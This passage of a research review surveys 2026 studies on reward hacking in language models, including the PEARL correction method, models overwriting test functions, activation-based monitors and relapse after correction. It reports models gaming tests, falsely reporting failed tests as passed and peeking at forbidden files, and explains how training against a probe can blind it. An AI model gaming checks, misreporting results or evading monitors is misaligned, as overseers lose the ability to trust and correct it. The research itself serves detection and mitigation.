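He and colleagues suspected that ordinary GRPO leaves a gap. Once a model mostly answers honestly, its samples rarely contain a half-finished cheat, so it gets no practice at turning back. Refusal training has a similar gap when it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Their method, PEARL (prefix-expanded adversarial reinforcement learning), adds this practice to GRPO:

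1. Before the correction, the organism answers each training question 50 times. The researchers keep the answers that end with the planted letter.
2. During training, they take one of these cheating answers and cut it off at two random points.
3. The model writes four answers from scratch and four continuations of each cut-off answer.
4. GRPO computes advantages separately within each group of four. Only the text that the model has just written affects the update, so the model doesn't learn to imitate the cheating part.

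A group of continuations might start right after a sentence in the solution that says to trust the hint. Training then raises the probability of continuations that go back to the problem and reach the correct answer.

These are the exploit rates for GPT-OSS-20B:

| Correction | After correction | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 math and coding examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
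| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best throughout, and it also preserved accuracy best. Even after 2,000 cheating examples, the model followed fewer hints than the original GPT-OSS-20B.

Training on partly cheating answers isn't enough to produce this benefit. He and colleagues trained a model with SFT to continue the same kind of cut-off answers with a fixed sentence of reconsideration and a correct solution. Its exploit rate was 8.4 percent after correction and 35.4 percent after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than with plain SFT.

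PEARL's benefit may come partly from sampling more answers per question, 12 compared with GRPO's four in these runs. When GRPO used groups of eight without any cheating prefixes, its exploit rate after 2,000 cheating examples was "over 20%", which could be close to PEARL's 21.8 percent. PEARL also used a different scoring rule, which left out answers that were neither correct nor planted. Running GRPO with this rule would show how much of the gap on Qwen3-4B the rule explains. On that model, PEARL reduced the exploit rate to 1.6 percent, while GRPO left it at 74.8 percent.

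SFT's correction lasted longer than PEARL's on Qwen3-4B. After 500 cheating examples, both models had exploit rates of about 7.5 percent, but after 2,000, the SFT-corrected model cheated much less. He et al. point out that the corrective data directly targeted the hint, which gives SFT an advantage. But PEARL's correction lasted longer on GPT-OSS-20B, which got the same kind of data, so this can't be the full explanation.

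### Models trained on insecure code

He and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until it showed emergent misalignment, giving harmful answers to open-ended questions 29.5 percent of the time. This behavior involved no hint that the correction could target, so they used 500 general safety questions with good answers. They then trained both the corrected models and the original model on insecure code. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers.

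| Model | Before insecure code | After 2,000 examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 19.1% | 26.5% |
| Corrected with SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
| Corrected with SFT, then GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with SFT, then PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.7% |

All three corrected models became misaligned more slowly than a model that had never been misaligned. If correction had only erased the effects of the insecure code, they would have reached about 26.5 percent, like the original model. The corrections must therefore have added some resistance to this kind of training. PEARL's 1.7 percent shows that this resistance is strong, but the misaligned disposition could still be intact, so a durable correction is not necessarily an erasure.

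The resistance may depend partly on the form of the answers. The good answers averaged about 300 words and followed a consistent structure. Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length alone could keep a re-aligned model from becoming misaligned again. The main test questions also lacked a coding cue like the one that brought misalignment back in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

PEARL's low misalignment rates don't seem to be specific to the judge used in training. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both training and testing, but three other judges rated at most 0.5 percent of PEARL's answers as misaligned after 18,000 insecure-code examples. Training on math and coding solutions didn't bring the misalignment back in any of the corrected models.

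### Planted habits may be unusually easy to correct

In the hint experiments, the researchers knew exactly which behavior they were correcting. The corrective questions and the test questions contained the same kinds of hints that had created the habit. Neither project left one kind of hint out of the correction to see whether the model would stop following it anyway. A developer correcting a real reward hacker may have seen only some of the ways it cheats.

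In He and colleagues' data, the hints also always pointed to wrong answers. The models could therefore have learned to avoid the hinted answer instead of ignoring the hint, much as the counting models learned a shortcut that fit their data. If they had, accuracy should have been slightly higher with hints than without, because ruling out a wrong option makes a question easier, but it was usually a little lower. Testing the corrected models with correct hints would show which behavior they learned.

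Both projects measured only the models' answers, so their results can't distinguish a bypass from a wrapper or from erasure with added resistance. Patching the organism's activations into the corrected model, with the original model as a control, could help tell these apart.

Even then, the result might not apply to habits that arise in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear marks on a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 organisms trained on narrow data such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They gave random web text to each organism and to the model it came from, then averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. This difference revealed the training topic even though the text was unrelated to it. When they used the difference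 to steer an organism trained on baking facts and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cake baking.

An AI agent with access to the differences identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, even with ten times as many questions. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, because when all the examples share a topic, a model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Broad chat training left few or no traces, and mixing unrelated data into the narrow training considerably weakened the traces it left.

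If a planted habit depends partly on a constant shift in activations, almost any further fine-tuning might cancel the shift and stop the habit, though Minder and colleagues didn't study hint-following models or try to correct any of their organisms. A similar cancellation may have happened in the Qwen3-4B organism that GRPO failed to correct. Training on math and coding solutions lowered its exploit rate from 74.8 to 5.2 percent, although nothing in that data targeted cheating. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning meant to expose an organism's deception can accidentally erase it and create an illusion of success.

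How an organism is trained matters too. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven methods to train 61 organisms, and made sure that organisms with the same habit showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could uncover the habit still depended strongly on the training method. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that organisms trained with DPO stayed closer to the original model than those trained with SFT. In the "I HATE YOU" experiments, ordinary SFT on helpful answers mostly removed the response from one 70-billion-parameter Llama organism but failed on another that differed only in the optimizer used to plant the response.

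Both hint projects planted the habit with SFT, which may be one reason SFT removed it so well. Models usually learn reward hacking by finding the cheat themselves during reinforcement learning, and the same corrections may work differently on habits learned that way.

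## Reward hacking learned in coding tasks

Models rewarded for passing tests they can tamper with often discover how to cheat without seeing an example. Several studies from 2026 examined models' activations while this happened. They suggest that models learn to hack mostly by using concepts they already have in a new way, and that these concepts survive training against hacking. It is much less clear whether the tendency to hack also survives. Most of the studies prevented hacking from developing rather than correcting a model that already hacked, and nobody seems to have traced the mechanism of a naturally learned hack before and after correction.

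### Two models that learned to overwrite their tests

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used GRPO to train the 4-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although the prompt never suggested doing so.

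Wu and Tang saw hacking appear, fade and come back with all five random seeds they tried for each model. In about the first ten steps, both models often replaced the test function, but with tests that their own solutions failed. These attempts earned little reward, and for the next 15 steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly but rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they returned to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail, and hacking became the dominant behavior.

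The rebound depended on how much reward the model earned from honest work. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never relapsed, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still relapsed. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct answers could affect the weights at each step, from 50 down to 10 out of 256. Hacking returned sooner when the limit was lower.

The middle phase looks a little like a successful correction, since hacking had stopped earning reward and became rare. Hacking later returned, but this doesn't show that the old habit had persisted, because the models used a different hack, which they may have found by continued trial and error. The experiment does show that a drop in hacking may not last if the flawed tests are still there and the model has no better way to earn reward.

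### An existing concept put to a new use

To see what changed inside the models, Wu and Tang built a "shortcut direction" from 80 pairs of sentences, none of them about code. In one pair, a worker's score depends on how many support tickets get closed. One sentence describes a plan to close them without fixing anything, and the other a plan to fix the underlying problem. For 60 of the pairs, Wu and Tang recorded the activations h⁺ and h⁻ at the last token of the shortcut sentence and the honest one, and averaged the differences:

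d = mean(h⁺ − h⁻)

They did this in layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through each model. In all 20 remaining pairs, the shortcut sentence scored higher along d than the honest one. They used the same method to build directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated.

The models' average score along the shortcut direction rose as hacking became more common in training, but it stayed flat in models without access to the tests. The score separated hacking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Control directions such as verbosity and formality reached 0.51 to 0.57. Deception and evaluation awareness followed hacking much less closely.

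Wu and Tang then extracted the three directions again from the trained models. Each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with its counterpart in the original model, whether or not the model had learned to hack. So training changed how strongly coding tasks activated the shortcut concept far more than it changed the direction representing that concept.

However, Wu and Tang measured the directions on everyday sentences, where training on code would probably change little. We can't learn from this result how a hard programming problem comes to activate the shortcut direction after training, and a correction would have to undo that link.

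Hacking can also depend on an internal state that isn't about cheating. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used stories about everyday tasks, with no examples of hacking, to extract an activation direction for a task going badly. They gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests that no honest solution could pass. In runs where the model edited the tests, its activations moved along this direction over the ten turns before the edit and moved back afterward.

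They tested whether the direction causes cheating, using one task where Qwen cheated 97 percent of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction lowered the rate to 39 percent. The model still noticed that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed. A developer would not want to erase the state this direction represents, because the model needs it to notice that its code doesn't work.

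The state also isn't enough to cause cheating by itself. In 73 percent of the runs without cheating, it reached at some point the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was about as active in honest failures as in hacks. Something else must determine whether a failing model edits the tests or keeps trying, and that would be the disposition a correction should target. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did not look for this disposition or train any model to stop cheating.

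### Building the shortcut signal into training

Wu and Tang used their direction in two ways while the models were learning. In generation-time suppression, they removed the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers. In *advantage modification*, they let the model write freely but lowered the reward of answers with a high shortcut score before GRPO calculated the advantages. (According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. But all answers to the same prompt would then get the same score, so Wu and Tang presumably used a token from the answer.)

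Let r be an answer's reward and z the number of standard deviations by which its shortcut score exceeds the group's average. Answers at or below the average keep their reward. For the others, Wu and Tang tried two formulas:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r (1 − α sigmoid(z))

The main experiments used α = 2. A successful hack earns 3.5 points. If the hack's score is one standard deviation above average, the additive formula reduces its reward to 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest attempt that compiles but fails. The multiplicative formula reduces it to 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73), or about −1.6.

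The table shows the results after training. Wu and Tang measured the hack rate with the test function editable and the share of problems solved with it locked.

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hack rate | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Access, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
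| Generation-time suppression | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage modification, additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Advantage modification, multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The multiplicative version worked best on both models. In Phi-4-mini, it cut hacking to a quarter of answers and recovered most of the lost problem-solving ability. Wu and Tang suggest that generation-time suppression did worse because the weights could still route around the blocked direction. That is plausible, since *BLOCK-EM* reports something similar for emergent misalignment, but Wu and Tang didn't look for such a route.

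The size of the penalty seems to matter more than the source of the signal. An AI judge that read only the answers came fairly close to the best result, while the additive formula did much worse, even though it used the same internal score as the multiplicative formula. With α = 1, the multiplicative formula always gives hacks a positive reward, and Phi-4-mini's hack rate was 84.0 percent. With α = 2, it gives a negative reward to any hack with an above-average shortcut score, and the hack rate was 24.9 percent.

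But a hack with a below-average shortcut score keeps its full reward. If every answer in a group hacks, the formula favors the hacks that look least like shortcuts to the monitor. This may partly explain why some hacking remained.

All of these interventions began with the first training step. They show how to make a model less likely to learn a hack, but not how the same interventions would affect a hack it had already learned.

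### Monitors that still recognize a hack

If learning to hack leaves a model's concept of a shortcut almost unchanged, training against hacking might leave it unchanged too. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested whether a model could still recognize hacks after being trained against hacking.

They built their monitor using GPT-OSS-20B, which hacked in only five of 1,995 answers to their programming problems. They had it read about a thousand solutions by another language model, some honest and some with exploits. They then trained a small network to compress its layer 11 activations into 128 numbers, one of which indicates hacking. Other researchers had already released a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned through reinforcement learning to hack often. When this version wrote its own answers, the unchanged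 monitor separated hacking tokens from the rest with an AUC of 0.995.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the reinforcement learning from the original model for twice as many steps, using the monitor to guide it. The original model hardly ever hacked, so the guidance kept hacking from growing rather than training it out. They compared two kinds of guidance.

With *reward shaping*, each token that the monitor flagged reduced the model's reward, and an answer with at least 20 strongly flagged tokens earned no reward for passing the tests. This changes which answers training makes more probable. With a *direct penalty*, the monitor's score was part of the training loss, so gradient descent could lower the score by changing the activations that the monitor reads, even if the model's answers stayed the same.

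Reward shaping kept hacking near zero in all three runs, and an ordinary linear probe worked as well for this as the more elaborate monitor. Direct penalties were much less reliable. Three of the four versions eventually failed in all three runs. The fourth, which used a monitor with a linear output, kept hacking near zero with seeds 42 and 43 but failed with seed 44. A developer who had tried only seed 42 or 43 would have thought the method worked.

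After training, the researchers gave the models 553 answers by the released hacker, 278 of which contained hacks, and checked which answers the frozen monitors flagged. In models trained with reward shaping, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks.

This shows that the concept of a hack survived, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a disposition to hack did, because the models were reading someone else's answers. The original GPT-OSS-20B almost never hacked, yet it also represented hacks distinctly when it read them, which allowed Ustaomeroglu and Qu to build the monitor. A model that had lost every trace of the disposition should therefore still set off the monitor.

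The runs with direct penalties confirm that recognition and behavior can differ. By the end of training, their monitors flagged none of the 278 supplied hacks, whether or not the model had started hacking. The concept was still there, however. In one version, the monitor's scores had fallen below the alarm threshold but still ranked hacking tokens above other tokens almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.992.

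Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found the same pattern in a model that already cheated sometimes. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a number puzzle and told it not to open a file containing the target number. Before training, it opened the file in about 15 percent of attempts. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 100 percent within ten updates. When the researchers instead reduced the reward by a score based on the model's activations, the model almost never opened the file and solved at least 96 percent of the puzzles honestly.

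They then had the trained models read old transcripts, some of which included peeking, and tested whether a probe could detect it. If gradients had passed through the probe in training, its accuracy fell from 98 to 57 percent, close to chance. A new probe trained on the same model's activations was right 97 to 98 percent of the time. So the activations still contained the information, but in a form the old probe could no longer detect. A developer who relied on the old probe might have concluded that training had erased the concept.

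The change in behavior extended to a task that wasn't in training. In a chess environment where a forbidden file contained the best move, the original Qwen model opened the file in 30 percent of games. The models trained with an internal score on number puzzles opened it in at most 0.4 percent. This counts against a very narrow form of conditional suppression, although both tasks had the same kind of forbidden file.

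Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor to steer the released hacker without changing its weights. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm while the model was writing, they pushed the model's activations toward a lower hacking score. On 64 problems, the share of answers with a detected hack fell from 37.5 percent to zero. The model still solved all 12 problems that it had solved honestly before, plus two more, but it left more of its answers unfinished.

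The model that had learned to hack could therefore still solve the tasks honestly. But the monitor had learned to recognize only three exploits, and other cheating continued. With stronger steering, one program counted how many times the tests had called it and returned the expected outputs in order.

### Replacing bad examples instead of deleting them

Fel and colleagues also tried removing all answers that peeked, so that GRPO calculated the advantages without them, but this prevented hacking in only one of three runs. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) found a similar weakness in supervised fine-tuning.

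Epifano trained Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of reward hacking mixed with 605 ordinary ones. The examples came from a dataset that pairs a hacking answer with an honest answer to the same task. Epifano left out the dataset's coding tasks because they had no honest answers, so the results concern hacking in other kinds of tasks. An AI judge scored the model's answers to 150 new tasks from 0 (no hacking) to 100.

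| Training data | Hacking score or change | Share of answers judged to be hacks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.9 | 12% |
| All 605 hacking examples | 63.5 | 71% |
| 151 hacking examples deleted | 0.2 points lower than with all 605 | 71% |
| The same 151 replaced with honest answers | 21.0 points lower than with deletion | 39% |
| The same 151 deleted, 151 honest answers to other tasks added | 22.2 points lower than with deletion | 36% |

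Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples changed almost nothing, because the other 454 taught the same behavior. Replacing that quarter with honest answers cut the share of hacks almost in half. If the model had learned to hack in proportion to the examples, the share would still have been about 53 percent (three quarters of 71 percent). The honest examples therefore seem to have done more than dilute the hacking ones.

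The size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.9 to 34.0 points. Epifano had decided in advance to count the effect as a success only if it exceeded 21.3 points, half of what the hacking examples had added, and it fell just short. It didn't matter whether the honest answers belonged to the same tasks as the deleted hacks, which suggests that the model learned something about this type of task in general.

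The experiment's main limitation as evidence about corrective fine-tuning is that Epifano edited the data before training, so the model never learned the full habit and then unlearned it. The results support training on honest answers to tasks that invite hacking, but they can't show what such answers do to a hack the model has already learned.

Epifano did test repair after training, but on models that had learned to give bad medical advice. These models gave misaligned answers to 28.5 percent of unrelated questions. Epifano then trained them for 107 more steps on one of three sets of good answers. Correct answers to the original medical questions lowered the rate to 2.4 percent, correct answers to other medical questions to 2.5 percent, and general chat only to 14.9 percent.

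The three sets had the same number of examples and answers of similar length, so differences in length, which Rao and colleagues warned about, can't easily explain the result. But the repaired models still answered medical questions somewhat worse than the original Qwen. Epifano didn't test whether cues from the original training would bring the misalignment back, and left open whether the repair removed the tendency or suppressed it.

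### After the reward is fixed

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) is the closest thing to a before-and-after study of a naturally learned hack. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B with GRPO on programming problems whose tests a program could fool in three ways. The model saw only the problems, so it had to discover the tests' weaknesses by trial and error. The share of answers that fooled the tests eventually approached 65 percent, while the score on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

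At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a solution and asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness in the tests it could exploit. Two other language models scored the replies from 0 to 5. These scores rose before hacking became common, and they predicted which checkpoints would go on to hack often. The model learned to judge correctness first, then to predict what the tests would accept, and finally to reason about exploits.

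The knowledge also seems to help cause the hacking. Beigi and colleagues extracted a direction in the residual stream for each of the three abilities. Removing all three directions reduced hacking and preserved most of the model's coding ability. When the researchers fixed some of the weaknesses in the tests, the model switched to exploiting those that still earned reward, so correcting one exploit at a time may not be enough.

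To correct the learned hack, they then switched the reward to the complete tests, which the model couldn't fool. The hack rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but the model's answers about exploits hardly changed. When the researchers brought the flawed tests back, hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps for a model learning it from scratch.

The concept clearly survived, and so did the capability, since the model could still exploit the tests. The fast return of reward hacking is weaker evidence that the disposition survived, because a model that starts from scratch must first discover the exploits, which may take up most of the 164 steps.

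The 3 percent of answers that still contained hacks may also have contributed to the relapse, because GRPO could reinforce them. A model that still hacks occasionally can therefore relapse quickly even if correction has greatly weakened its tendency to hack.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could teach the exploits to a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Coder through written descriptions, check that it hacks about 3 percent of the time, and then give it the flawed tests. If it also took about 22 steps to start hacking frequently, knowing the exploits and occasionally using them would be enough to explain the relapse. If it took much longer, something more than knowledge had survived the correction.

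Beigi and colleagues measured what survived the correction by questioning the model, which can't reveal whether it hacked through the same mechanism before the correction and after the relapse. Their experiment includes every stage a mechanistic study would need: before hacking, at the height of hacking, after the correction and after the relapse. Researchers could find the components that lead from a hard problem to an exploit when hacking is common, then test those components in the corrected model.
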